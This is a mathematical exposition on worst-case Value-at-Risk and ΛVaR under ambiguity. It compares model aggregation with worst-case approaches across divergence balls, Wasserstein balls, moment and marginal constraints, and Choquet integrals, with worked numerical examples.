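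Mao and colleagues show that model aggregation never gives a smaller number than the worst-case approach, as long as the risk measure does not fall when exceedance probabilities rise. ΛVaR meets this condition for every Λ, since higher exceedance probabilities can only make acceptable levels unacceptable. Liu and Schied point out that, if the loss is bounded above, model aggregation gives ΛVaR under v whether or not Λ is increasing. The theorem for increasing Λ can therefore be read as a statement that model aggregation and the worst-case approach agree.

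When the two numbers disagree, averaging the models gives a reason to distrust the smaller one. Suppose a Bayesian in the four-scenario example gives P1 a weight of 0.4 and P2 a weight of 0.6. The averaged probability of losing more than 10 is 0.056, above the tolerated 0.05, and the averaged probability of losing more than 20 is 0.036, above the tolerated 0.035. The Bayesian's ΛVaR is therefore 100, whereas the worst case over the two models taken separately is 20. This cannot happen with an increasing Λ, because an averaged probability never exceeds the upper probability.

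Adding all averages to the ambiguity set closes the gap in this example by raising the worst-case ΛVaR to 100, but it does not always close the gap. If the tolerated probability from 20 onwards is 0.0385 instead of 0.035, the value under v is still 100, but every average of P1 and P2 has a ΛVaR of 10 or 20. This is because 10 is unacceptable only if the weight on P1 is above 0.25, and 20 is unacceptable only if that weight is below 0.15.

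### The last unacceptable level

ΛVaR is the first acceptable level. An evaluator could instead use the last unacceptable level,

sup{ x : P(X > x) > Λ(x) }.

If the acceptable levels form a half-line, the two numbers are equal. If there are gaps, the last unacceptable level lies above all of them. Frittelli and colleagues' original definition works this way.

With this definition the equivalence holds for every Λ and every ambiguity set. A supremum exceeds Λ(x) exactly when at least one of the numbers in the collection does, so the set of unacceptable levels under v is the union of the models' sets of unacceptable levels. Whatever the shape of these sets, the supremum of their union is the supremum of their separate suprema, so the last unacceptable level under v is the worst case over the models. By contrast, the infimum of an intersection can be larger than each of the separate infima,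 as the example with P1 and P2 shows.

For the decreasing function in that example, the last unacceptable level is 20 under P1 and 100 under both P2 and v. Han and Liu prove the same result for sets of distributions, again with no condition on Λ or on the set.

There is a more general reason for this. Chambers and colleagues point out that max-stability, one of the two axioms from which they derive ΛVaR, says that the worst-case approach and model aggregation agree for any two distributions. Under mild regularity conditions, they prove that the max-stable rules are those of the form

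sup over x of ψ(x, P(X > x)),

where ψ never falls as the exceedance probability rises and satisfies a one-sided continuity condition. The worst case over models is then a supremum over models of a supremum over levels. Taking the two suprema in the opposite order gives the same number, and the continuity condition allows v(X > x) to replace the supremum over models inside ψ. The last unacceptable level has this form, with ψ equal to x if P(X > x) > Λ(x) and to minus infinity otherwise. So does the benchmark-loss VaR, whose worst case can therefore also be computed from v.

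When Λ is decreasing, mixing a position with a sure loss can also produce a ΛVaR higher than that of either. Using the last unacceptable level prevents this for any Λ, because every higher level is acceptable and the proof for increasing Λ uses only this fact.

### Sets of distributions

Han and Liu start from a set of distributions for a single loss and form two extremal distributions by taking the lowest and the highest distribution function at each point. These correspond to the highest and the lowest curve of exceedance probabilities, respectively. For four definitions of ΛVaR, they ask whether the worst case over the set equals the value computed from the highest curve, and whether the best case equals the value computed from the lowest. Their main theorem, translated into the tail convention, gives the following conditions under which these equalities hold.

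| Definition | Worst case, from the highest curve | Best case, from the lowest curve |
|---|---|---|
| inf{ x : P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) } | Λ increasing | curve attained |
| inf{ x : P(X > x) < Λ(x) } | Λ increasing, curve attained | always |
| sup{ x : P(X > x) > Λ(x) } | always | Λ increasing, curve attained |
| sup{ x : P(X > x) ≥ Λ(x) } | curve attained | Λ increasing |

A curve is attained if, at each level, some distribution in the set has an exceedance probability exactly equal to the curve's value. This always holds for a finite set, so two analysts with two models only need to check whether Λ is increasing, and only for the four entries that mention it. If a condition fails, the value from the highest curve is still an upper bound on the worst case, and the value from the lowest curve is still a lower bound on the best case.

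The two entries marked "always" involve unions, because the extremal curve satisfies the strict inequality at a level exactly when at least one distribution does. The best case of ordinary ΛVaR, in the first row, also comes from a union, but its inequality is weak, so some distribution must attain the curve. Neither best case needs an increasing Λ. For the decreasing Λ in the four-scenario example, the smaller of the two ΛVaRs and the ΛVaR under the lower probability u are both 10.

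Attainment can fail even when Λ is increasing. In Han and Liu's counterexample, the tolerated probability is 1/4 below 0, 1/2 from 0 up to 1, and 3/4 from 1 onwards. The nth distribution gives a loss of 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/(2n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and no loss otherwise. Under the definition in the last row, each distribution has the value 0, because its exceedance probability between 0 and 1 is below 1/2. The highest curve equals 1/2 on that interval, so its value is 1.

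Han and Liu find that, for the sets used in practice, it can be hard to verify that the highest curve is attained. For an increasing Λ, they replace the definition in the last row with the sufficient condition that the supremum of P(X ≥ x) over the set is continuous in x and attained by some distribution at each x. Even when the theorem gives the right value, the set may contain no distribution that produces it. They note that this happens for the worst-case lower quantile when the set consists of all distributions with given moments.

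For a single loss, a set of distributions and a set of probability models lead to the same calculation. Every model in an ambiguity set gives X a distribution, and the highest exceedance curve of these distributions is v(X > x). Conversely, any set of distributions becomes a set of probability models if we treat each possible value of the loss as a scenario. But the highest curve for X contains only the upper probabilities of the events X > x, so, like P3, it does not give the worst case for other positions on the same scenarios, whereas v does. Evaluating a portfolio of several assets also requires their joint behaviour, which a separate set of distributions for each asset does not specify.

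Bellini and Liebrich draw the same distinction between the two papers. They describe Liu and Schied's result as covering monotone Λ. That description is too broad for the definition that takes an infimum, because the proof covers only one direction of monotonicity and the counterexample rules out the other.

### Strictness at large losses

The equivalence survives when Λ is increasing, which Han and Liu describe as a tendency to tolerate greater probabilities as losses grow. It fails for the decreasing Λ of the prudent agent for whom Frittelli and colleagues introduced ΛVaR.

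Part of the conflict arises because ΛVaR is the first acceptable level. Suppose the two analysts begin with a constant tolerance of 0.05, so that the worst-case VaR is 20. A supervisor who wants more protection against large losses then lowers the tolerance to 0.035 at levels from 20 onwards. The worst-case ΛVaR is still 20. Under P1, the probability of a loss above 20 is only 0.03, which is within the stricter tolerance. Under P2, that probability exceeds 0.035, but the calculation stops at 10, where the tolerance is still 0.05. If the supervisor lowers the tolerance from 20 onwards to below 0.03, the worst case jumps to 100.

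The last unacceptable level rises from 20 to 100 when the tolerance falls to 0.035, as intended under the stricter rule. A supervisor who wants a decreasing Λ can therefore keep both the equivalence and the sensitivity to extreme losses by replacing the infimum definition with this one. The values under v also respond in this example, but using v with the infimum definition does not always work. When the tolerance drops at 30, v gives 20, although levels from 30 up to 100 are unacceptable under P2.

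Some difficulties remain after the change of definition. Han and Liu prove that with a decreasing Λ, the disproportionate effect of adding a sure loss occurs under all four definitions. The last unacceptable level can also be sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If P2's probability for the loss of 100 were 0.035 instead of 0.04, with the other 0.005 added to "no loss", the worst case would fall from 100 to 20.

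An increasing Λ can also be cautious. If Λ rises from 0.02 to 0.05, ΛVaR is never less than VaR at 0.05, and v gives the worst-case ΛVaR over any set of models. But an increasing Λ does not make ΛVaR sensitive to the size of extreme losses. If Λ jumps from 0.02 to 0.05 at 50, the worst-case ΛVaR in the example is 50 whether the worst loss is 100 or 1,000.

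## How is the capacity computed for common sets of models?

To find a worst-case VaR, the evaluator computes the upper probability v of the events X > x and then reads off a quantile. The difficulty of the first step depends on the ambiguity set.

For a finite list of models, the capacity v of an event is its largest probability under any model in the list. With n scenarios there are 2ⁿ events, but computing the VaR of one position requires the capacities of at most n of them. To find these, one sorts the scenarios from the largest loss to the smallest, adds up the probabilities in that order under each model, and keeps the largest total at each step. If another position's losses rank the scenarios differently, the totals have to be computed again.

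Often the evaluator has only one model, P, and doubts it. The ambiguity set then consists of all models close enough to P. For some measures of closeness, v(A) depends only on P(A), and the worst-case VaR is an ordinary VaR under P at a stricter level.

### Divergence balls

Let Q be a model that gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P. The density dQ/dP is the factor by which Q multiplies the probability of each outcome. A φ-divergence measures how far this factor strays from 1:

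D(Q‖P) = E_P[ φ(dQ/dP) ],

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The choice φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and φ(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The ambiguity set is the ball of all models Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ δ, for some radius δ > 0.

Liu and Schied prove that v(A) = g(P(A)) for every event A, where g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1 and, for x strictly between 0 and 1,

g(x) = sup{ t in [x, 1] : x φ(t/x) + (1 − x) φ((1 − t)/(1 − x)) ≤ δ }.

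Suppose that Q is in the ball, with P(A) = x and Q(A) = t. The density of Q with respect to P has average t/x on A and (1 − t)/(1 − x) outside A. Replacing the density by these two averages gives a new model that still assigns A the probability t. Because φ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, so the replacement does not increase the divergence and the new model is also in the ball. To compute v(A), it is therefore enough to consider models whose density is constant on A and constant outside it. Their divergence is the expression in the definition of g, which depends on A only through x.

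If φ is finite, strictly convex and grows faster than linearly, as in both examples, then g is continuous and rises strictly until it reaches 1. In that case g(P(X > x)) ≤ α exactly when P(X > x) ≤ g⁻¹(α), so

sup{ VaR_α^Q(X) : D(Q‖P) ≤ δ } = VaR^P at level g⁻¹(α).

The stricter level depends on α, φ and δ, but not on the loss or on P. A bank that already computes VaR under P can therefore obtain the worst-case VaR of every portfolio by changing only the level. For an increasing Λ, the worst-case ΛVaR is the ΛVaR under P with g⁻¹(Λ(x)) in place of Λ(x).

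Statisticians reached the result for quantiles earlier. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) wanted a predictive model's error margins to stay valid when new data differ from the old. They cite image classifiers whose accuracy fell by 3–15% on a new test set built the same way as the original. They set the margin to the worst-case quantile of the prediction errors over a divergence ball, and prove that this is an ordinary quantile at a shifted level.

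### Numbers for a normal loss

Suppose that X is standard normal under P and α = 0.05, so that plain VaR is 1.645. For the chi-squared divergence, the condition in the definition of g simplifies to (t − x)² ≤ δx(1 − x), which gives

g(x) = x + √(δx(1 − x))

until g reaches 1. With δ = 0.1, solving g(x) = 0.05 gives a stricter level of about 0.0135 and a worst-case VaR of about 2.21. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such closed form, but a numerical search gives a level of about 0.0027 and a VaR of about 2.78.

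A simpler ambiguity set limits the density directly, to lie between constants k₁ < 1 and k₂ > 1. This is also a divergence ball, for a φ that is zero between the two constants and infinite elsewhere, and

g(x) = min{ k₂x, k₁x + 1 − k₁ }.

If no event can be more than twice as likely as under P, then k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 2, so the level is 0.025 and the VaR is 1.96. Raising k₁ to 1/2 does not change the VaR, because the limit set by k₁ binds only for events with a probability above 1/3 under P.

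| Ambiguity set | Stricter level | Worst-case VaR | Density on the tail event |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.05 | 1.645 | 1 |
| Density at most 2 | 0.025 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Chi-squared, δ = 0.1 | 0.0135 | 2.21 | 3.7 |
| Kullback-Leibler, δ = 0.1 | 0.0027 | 2.78 | 18.6 |

The last column shows how many times more likely the worst model makes a loss above the worst-case VaR. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the factor is almost 19. This divergence penalises a large density only slightly more than in proportion to its size, so a model can make a rare event much more likely with only a small increase in divergence.

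At a radius of 0.1, the chi-squared ball contains normal distributions with the mean shifted by up to about 0.31, and the Kullback-Leibler ball contains shifts of up to about 0.45. These shifts alone would raise VaR to 1.95 and 2.09, respectively. The rest of the increase comes from non-normal models whose density jumps at the worst-case VaR. An evaluator who finds such models implausible should choose a smaller set.

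The same radius represents different amounts of doubt under different divergences, and definitions of a single divergence also vary. Cauchois and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of (t − 1)², so a radius of 0.05 in their convention corresponds to 0.1 here. They call the choice of φ and the radius a longstanding problem and propose estimating the radius from the shifts already present in the data.

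The total variation distance uses φ(t) = |t − 1|/2, which grows no faster than linearly. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the closed form for this distance, which in the tail convention is g(x) = min{ x + δ, 1 } for x > 0. A radius of 0.01 lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.04 and raises VaR to 1.75. At a radius of 0.05 or more, the worst-case VaR is infinite, because every remote event has a probability above 0.05 under some model in the set.

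### Limits of divergence balls

The four-scenario example shows how much larger a ball can be than a short list of models. The chi-squared divergence of P2 from P1 is about 0.133, so a ball around P1 needs at least that radius to contain P2. At α = 0.05, the worst-case VaR of X over the ball of that radius is 100, compared with 20 for the two models alone. The ball contains models that give the loss of 100 a probability of 0.09, more than twice what either analyst believes. The worst case stays at 20 only for radii up to about 0.0137. No divergence ball around P2 contains P1, because P2 gives the loss of 20 probability zero.

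The same restriction matters when P is the empirical distribution of past losses. No model in the ball then gives positive probability to a loss larger than the largest one on record. With 1,000 different past losses, plain VaR at 0.05 is the 51st largest. For the balls in the table above, the worst-case VaR is the 14th largest under the chi-squared divergence and the third largest under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it depends on very few observations. A guarantee still holds if the n past losses are independent draws from one distribution and the next loss comes from another distribution within the radius of the first. Cauchois and colleagues show that the next loss then exceeds the worst-case quantile with probability at most α + c/(n + 1), where c depends on α, φ and the radius.

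For very small x, the chi-squared g(x) is close to √(δx), so if P(X > t) falls like t⁻⁴, the upper probability falls only like t⁻². *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that, for the standard divergences, a ball of any fixed positive radius contains models with heavier tails than P. For divergences that grow like Kullback-Leibler, some of these models can have an infinite mean even if the mean under P is finite.

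At α = 0.001, the level the Basel rules use for default risk, the VaR of a standard normal loss is 3.09. The chi-squared ball with δ = 0.1 raises it to 4.27, and the Kullback-Leibler ball with the same radius raises it to about 14.4, so a radius that seems moderate at α = 0.05 can be useless at α = 0.001. A limit of 2 on the density works better because it halves the level for every α, and here it gives a VaR of 3.29.

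### Density bounds that vary by scenario

An evaluator may trust P in ordinary times but not in a crisis. The upper limit on the density can then be a random variable Y that is larger in the doubtful scenarios. If the only lower limit is zero and E_P[Y] is finite and greater than 1, Liu and Schied find that

v(A) = min{ 1, E_P[Y on A] },

where E_P[Y on A] is the expectation of Y counted only over the outcomes in A.

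No model in the set gives A a probability above this value. If the expectation of Y on A is at most 1, a model attains the value when its density equals Y on A and the remaining probability is spread over the complement, which has room for it because E_P[Y] is greater than 1. If the expectation on A exceeds 1, the density on A is Y scaled down so that A has probability 1.

For example, let P be P1, and let Y be 3 in the scenario with the loss of 100 and 1 in the other three. The upper probability of "loss 100" is 0.09 and that of "loss 20" is 0.05, so at α = 0.05 only "loss 20" is negligible. Under P1, however, "loss 20" is more likely than "loss 100", with probability 0.05 against 0.03. No single stricter level under P1 works for all losses, because it would have to be at least 0.05 to make "loss 20" negligible and below 0.03 to keep "loss 100" from being negligible.

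Liu and Schied conclude that the worst-case ΛVaR is in general a ΛVaR under a capacity rather than a probability. This holds if Λ must stay the same. If the level may also change, a probability other than P is enough. Let R have density Y/E_P[Y] with respect to P. Since α is below 1, v(A) ≤ α exactly when R(A) ≤ α/E_P[Y], so the worst-case VaR at level α is the VaR under R at level α/E_P[Y], for every loss. In the example, E_P[Y] is 1.06, the new level is about 0.047, and R gives the four scenarios probabilities of about 0.849, 0.019, 0.047 and 0.085.

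If the density also has a lower limit Y₁ that varies by scenario, and Y₂ is the upper limit, Liu and Schied's formula simplifies to

v(A) = min{ E_P[Y₂ on A], 1 − E_P[Y₁ outside A] }.

The first term is the most probability that A can hold, and the second is what remains after the complement receives its minimum. On a finite list of scenarios, such limits give a range for the probability of each scenario. Suppose the two analysts in the running example report only these ranges: exactly 0.90 for no loss, 0.02 to 0.06 for the loss of 10, 0 to 0.05 for the loss of 20, and 0.03 to 0.04 for the loss of 100. For losses above 10, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.08, so the upper probability is 0.08, as before. The ranges reproduce v for every event here, so the evaluator doesn't need the original models.

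### Known mean and variance

The remaining sets restrict the distribution of a particular loss, so each loss needs its own calculation. Han and Liu study three such sets and, under the conditions of their theorem, compute the worst-case ΛVaR from the highest exceedance curve.

Suppose first that the evaluator knows only that X has mean m and a standard deviation of at most s. For x ≥ m, the highest exceedance probability is

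s² / (s² + (x − m)²),

a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. Setting it equal to α gives the worst-case VaR,

m + s√((1 − α)/α).

At α = 0.05 this worst-case VaR is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for a normal loss. The distributions that come close to it have only two outcomes. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a loss of 4.36 has probability 0.05 and a gain of about 0.23 has probability 0.95. The lower quantile of this distribution is −0.23, because a larger loss has probability 0.05, which the evaluator tolerates. Making the large loss slightly smaller and slightly more likely gives a VaR just below 4.36. The worst case is therefore a supremum that no distribution attains.

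Information about higher moments lowers the worst-case VaR considerably. Han and Liu's formula also covers a limit on the average of |X − m|^p for any p > 1. For example, a standard normal loss has mean 0 and fourth central moment 3. Over all models with mean 0 and a fourth central moment of at most 3, the worst-case VaR at 0.05 is about 2.78.

In their numerical example, the loss has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the tolerated probability changes at a loss of 2. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the worst-case ΛVaR is 3.00, compared with 2.00 for a normal loss. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the equivalence requires the last unacceptable level, whose worst case is 5.36, compared with 2.64 for a normal loss.

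The mean-and-variance case has long been studied in portfolio choice, where optimal portfolios can be extremely sensitive to errors in the estimated means and covariances. *Worst-case Value-at-Risk and robust portfolio optimization* (El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry, 2003) assumes only bounds on these quantities and shows how to handle the resulting problem with conic programming, a tractable form of convex optimisation.

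If the means and covariances of the assets are known, the worst-case VaR of a portfolio at 0.05 is its expected loss plus 4.36 times its standard deviation. Both terms are convex in the portfolio weights, which makes the problem tractable, although VaR under a single model is generally not convex. The convexity holds for portfolios of the given assets but may fail for other losses that depend on them, such as the loss on an option. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) notes that the worst-case ES over the same set of models equals the worst-case VaR.

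### Wasserstein balls

A divergence compares the probabilities of events and ignores how far apart the losses are. The Wasserstein distance measures the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability along the scale of losses. For two distributions F and G and an exponent p ≥ 1, it is

( ∫ |VaR_u(F) − VaR_u(G)|^p du )^(1/p), with u running from 0 to 1.

Let the ambiguity set contain all distributions within a distance ε of a reference distribution G. Its worst-case VaR at level α is the number l that solves

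∫ max{ l − VaR_u(G), 0 }^p du = ε^p, with u running from 0 to α.

For VaR to reach l under a model, a share α of the probability must lie at l or beyond. The smallest change that achieves this raises the losses that are already the largest, and the left-hand side is the size of that change.

When p = 1, the solution is at most the ES of G plus ε/α, and it is close to this bound if losses above l are rare under G. For a standard normal reference with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, ES is 2.06 and the worst-case VaR is about 4.06. Han and Liu report 5.06 for a normal loss with mean 1, using the last unacceptable level and a tolerance that drops from 0.2 to 0.05 at a loss of 2. The exponent also has a large effect. With p = 2, moving probability a long way adds more to the distance between models, and the worst-case VaR of the standard normal loss is only about 2.38 for the same ε and α.

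A Wasserstein ball allows losses that are impossible under the reference, unlike a divergence ball. If G makes a loss of 0 certain, every divergence ball gives a worst-case VaR of 0, but the Wasserstein ball with p = 1 and ε = 0.1 gives 2 at α = 0.05. The Wasserstein ball is therefore more suitable when the reference comes from a short record and the evaluator fears a loss larger than any in it.

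For portfolios, Han and Liu use a result of Mao and colleagues that turns a ball around the joint distribution of the assets into a ball around the distribution of the portfolio loss. The second ball's radius is ε times a norm of the portfolio weights. With Euclidean distance between asset losses, equal weights in n assets give a radius of ε/√n, which is half as large for four assets as for one.

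*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines elements of these approaches in a set with two parameters. In terms of losses, ε allows a small local change, in which every loss may move by up to ε, and ρ allows a global one, in which a share ρ of the probability may move anywhere. The upper probability of a loss above x is then P(X > x − ε) + ρ, capped at 1, and the worst-case VaR is ε plus the VaR under P at level α − ρ. For a standard normal loss with ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the worst-case VaR is 1.85. Once ρ reaches α, the worst case becomes trivial, as it does for total variation.

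An evaluator can also require models to be close to more than one reference distribution. *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* (2026) bounds VaR at level 0.005 over the distributions that lie in several balls at once, by bounding averages of quantiles just below and just above that level. The upper probability over an intersection is at most the smallest of the upper probabilities over the separate balls. It can be strictly smaller, because the worst model in one ball may lie outside another.

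### Known marginals and unknown dependence

A bank may have good data on each business line but none on how their losses move together. The ambiguity set then contains every joint distribution with the given marginals, which are the distributions of the separate losses. The distribution of the total loss can therefore differ from model to model.

For two standard normal losses, the worst-case VaR of the sum at α = 0.05 is 3.92. The sum can exceed 3.92 only if at least one loss exceeds 1.96, and the probability of that is at most 0.025 + 0.025. The probability that the sum exceeds 3.92 approaches this bound if both losses are in their worst 5% at the same time, but within that tail the largest values of one occur with the smallest values of the other. Nearly all sums in the tail then exceed 3.92. The VaR of the sum would be 3.29 if the two losses always moved together, and 2.33 if they were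 independent.

For n losses, Han and Liu use a formula that is valid when the marginal densities are all decreasing, or all increasing, in the relevant tail, as they are for normal, lognormal, exponential and Pareto losses at small α. The highest probability that the sum exceeds x is the infimum of

Σᵢ (1/(x − r)) ∫ P(Xᵢ > y) dy, with y running from rᵢ to x − r + rᵢ,

over all numbers r₁, …, rₙ whose sum r is below x. For three standard normal losses, it gives a worst-case VaR of about 6.14.

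If an investor divides a fixed amount equally among assets with standard normal losses, the worst-case VaR is 1.645 with one asset, 1.96 with two and 2.05 with three. It cannot exceed 2.06, the ES of a single asset, because VaR is at most ES and the ES of a sum is at most the sum of the ES values. Han and Liu prove more generally that worst-case VaR penalises diversification when assets have identical marginals. The penalty arises because nothing is assumed about dependence, and even a modest limit on joint losses would exclude the worst models.

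### Small balls and the upper quantile

For a standard normal loss, the worst-case VaR over a ball approaches plain VaR as the radius δ shrinks to zero. At α = 0.05, plain VaR is 1.645, and the worst-case VaR over a chi-squared ball is 2.21 for δ = 0.1, 1.85 for δ = 0.01 and 1.71 for δ = 0.001. The increase over plain VaR is roughly proportional to √δ, so dividing the radius by ten divides the increase by only about three.

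As δ shrinks to zero, worst-case VaR tends in general to the upper quantile at α. Liu and Schied prove this for divergences with the properties that make g invertible. For every positive δ and every x strictly between 0 and 1, g(x) is greater than x, so the stricter level g⁻¹(α) is below α. This level rises towards α as δ shrinks, and VaR at levels that approach α from below tends to the upper quantile at α. The upper quantile is larger than VaR at α if the exceedance probability equals α over an interval of losses.

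This happens under P2 at α = 0.04, where plain VaR is 10. The worst-case VaR over any divergence ball around P2 is 100, however small the radius. Every such ball contains a model that gives the loss of 100 a probability slightly above 0.04, and under that model VaR is 100. Wasserstein balls behave the same way. With p = 1, the worst-case VaR at this level is 100 + 25ε, which tends to 100 as ε tends to 0.

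For an increasing Λ, Liu and Schied show that as δ falls to 0, the worst-case ΛVaR tends to the version of ΛVaR that corresponds to the upper quantile, sup{ x : P(X > x) ≥ Λ(x) }. If the two versions differ, the worst-case figure jumps at δ = 0, which is a reason for caution about the plain figure. A capital requirement of 10 under P2 depends on the probability of the largest loss not exceeding 0.04 by any amount, and no data could establish that.

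## Does the equivalence hold for means and Expected Shortfall?

The equivalence does not generally hold for means or Expected Shortfall (ES). The worst-case mean, the largest expected loss under any model in the ambiguity set, can be smaller than the Choquet integral of the loss with respect to the upper probability v. The worst-case ES can also be smaller than the ES computed from v. Both gaps appear in the four-scenario example.

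| | P1 | P2 | Worst case | Under v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| ES at 0.05 | 68 | 82 | 82 | 84 |

ES at 0.05 averages VaR over the levels from 0 to 0.05. Under P1, VaR is 100 for levels below 0.03 and 20 for the rest, so ES is (3 + 0.4)/0.05 = 68. Under P2, VaR is 100 below 0.04 and 10 for the rest, so ES is 82. Under v, VaR is 100 below 0.04 and 20 for the rest, so ES is 84.

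### Why means differ from quantiles

The mean of X is the area under its exceedance curve, which splits into three strips:

| Part of the loss | P1 | P2 | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From 10 to 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| From 20 to 100 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The column for v combines the second strip of P1 with the third strip of P2, and neither model has both. In general,

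sup ∫ P(X > x) dx ≤ ∫ sup P(X > x) dx,

where both suprema run over the ambiguity set. On the left, one model must supply the whole curve. On the right, each level x can have its own worst model. This freedom makes no difference to VaR, because one model that gives the event X > x a probability above α is enough to make the level x unacceptable.

The same contrast appears when we integrate over confidence levels. Grigorova recalls that a Choquet integral equals the average of the Choquet quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. For v, these quantiles are the worst-case VaRs, so the integral is their average. In the example, the worst-case VaR is 100 under P2 at levels below 0.04, and 20 under P1 at levels from 0.04 to 0.08. The Choquet integral therefore uses both models, whereas the worst-case mean requires the same model at every level.

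For a finite set of models, the worst-case mean equals the Choquet integral only if one model has the highest exceedance probability at almost every x. Wang and Ziegel note that the worst-case ES also equals the ES under v when the models are ordered in this way. A weaker condition is enough for ES, because ES does not depend on differences between probabilities that are all above α. For example, suppose the loss is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0 and 20. At positive x, the model with standard deviation 20 has the highest exceedance probability, and ES at 0.05 depends only on positive x, so the worst-case ES and the ES under v are both 41.3. But at negative x, the model with the smallest standard deviation has the highest exceedance probability, so the Choquet integral under v is about 8.0, even though the mean is 0 under every model.

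Quantiles are exceptional within a large class of rules. For a non-negative loss and a single model P, consider rules of the form

∫ h(P(X > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity,

where h increases from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1. The mean has h(p) = p, ES has h(p) = min{p/α, 1}, and VaR has h(p) = 1 if p > α and 0 otherwise. Wang, Wei and Willmot (2019), in *Characterization, Robustness and Aggregation of Signed Choquet Integrals*, characterise a broader class, in which h need not increase, by a form of continuity and additivity for losses that rise and fall together.

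Suppose h(p) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for some p. Under one model, the loss is 1 with certainty. Under another, it is 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The rule gives 1 under the first model and 2h(p) under the second. Under their upper probability it gives 1 + h(p), which is larger than both values. The equivalence can therefore hold for every ambiguity set only if h takes only the values 0 and 1, and the only such rules are quantiles and the smallest and largest possible losses.

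### Models that leave v unchanged

The worst-case VaRs do not determine the worst-case mean or ES. Adding the model P3, with probabilities 0.90, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, to the set leaves v and every worst-case VaR unchanged. But it raises the worst-case mean of X from 4.6 to 5.0 and the worst-case ES at 0.05 from 82 to 84, with both new values attained under P3.

Evaluators who agree on all worst-case means also agree on all worst-case VaRs. A loss of 1 on an event A and 0 otherwise has mean P(A), so its worst-case mean is v(A). Worst-case means therefore determine v, which determines the worst-case VaRs. So worst-case means contain more information about the ambiguity set than worst-case VaRs do. On a finite list of scenarios, the worst-case means of all losses determine the set up to averages and limits of its members.

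The 0–1 losses also show that no other capacity would work in place of v. If the worst-case mean over P1 and P2 were a Choquet integral, its capacity at A would have to equal the worst-case mean of the 0–1 loss on A, which is v(A). But the Choquet integral of X under v is 5.0, while the worst-case mean is 4.6. By the same argument, the capacity for ES at level α would have to be min{v(A)/α, 1}, which gives 84, while the worst-case ES is 82.

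### When the worst-case mean equals the Choquet integral

A probability Q is dominated by v if Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every event A. Every model in the ambiguity set satisfies this condition, and so does P3. A theorem of Schmeidler implies that if v is submodular, then using all such probabilities closes the gap for every loss:

∫ X dv = sup{ E_Q[X] : Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every event A }.

On a finite list of scenarios, we can construct a probability that attains the supremum. We list the scenarios from the largest loss to the smallest. We give the first scenario its upper probability, and each later scenario the amount by which it raises the upper probability of the scenarios listed so far. These amounts add up to 1 and define a probability Q. By construction, Q(X > x) = v(X > x) for every x, so the mean of X under Q is the Choquet integral. In the example, the amounts for X are 0.04 for the loss of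 100, 0.04 for 20, 0.02 for 10 and 0.90 for no loss, so Q is P3.

It remains to check that v dominates Q. Submodularity means that a scenario raises v by at least as much when it joins a collection as when it joins a larger one containing that collection. Suppose we add the scenarios in any event A one at a time, in the listed order. Each scenario joins only the earlier members of A, which are a subset of all the earlier scenarios on the list, so it raises v by at least its probability under Q. Summing these increases gives v(A) ≥ Q(A). No probability dominated by v can have a larger mean than Q, because its exceedance probabilities are never above those of v.

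In the example, the dominated probabilities are the weighted averages of P1, P2, P3 and a fourth model with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03. Averaging models cannot raise the largest mean, so an evaluator who adds P3 and the fourth model to P1 and P2 gets a worst-case mean equal to the Choquet integral for every position on these scenarios.

On infinite spaces, the theorem may also require set functions that are additive only over finitely many events. Liu and colleagues show that ordinary probabilities are enough if the capacity is continuous.

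Without submodularity, even the largest mean over all dominated probabilities can be smaller than the Choquet integral. In the earlier example, one model gives probability one half to each of the first two scenarios, and another gives one half to each of the last two. Suppose a position loses 10 in each of the first two scenarios, 20 in the third and nothing in the fourth. Its mean loss is 10 under both models. The position is the sum of two others, one that loses 10 in the first and third scenarios and one that loses 10 in the second and third. For each of these two, the upper probability of a loss is one half, so no dominated probability gives the sum a mean loss above 10. But the Choquet integral is 15, because a loss above 0 has upper probability 1 and a loss above 10 has upper probability one half.

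A submodular upper probability does not guarantee that the worst-case mean equals the Choquet integral if the ambiguity set leaves out some probabilities that the upper probability dominates. The chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 around a standard normal model has a submodular upper probability, but its worst-case mean loss is about 0.32 and the Choquet integral is about 0.475. The set of all models whose density relative to the standard normal is at most 2 contains every probability that its upper probability dominates, and both values are about 0.80.

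### Choquet Expected Shortfall

Liu and colleagues extend ES to capacities by averaging Choquet quantiles:

ES_α^w(X) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_t^w(X) dt, with t running from 0 to α.

They call this Choquet Expected Shortfall (Choquet ES). At α = 1 it is the Choquet integral for w. If w is the upper probability v, Choquet ES is the average of the worst-case VaRs, which Wang and Ziegel study as "integral Max-ES".

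Choquet ES is itself a Choquet integral, for the capacity

w_α(A) = min{ w(A)/α, 1 }.

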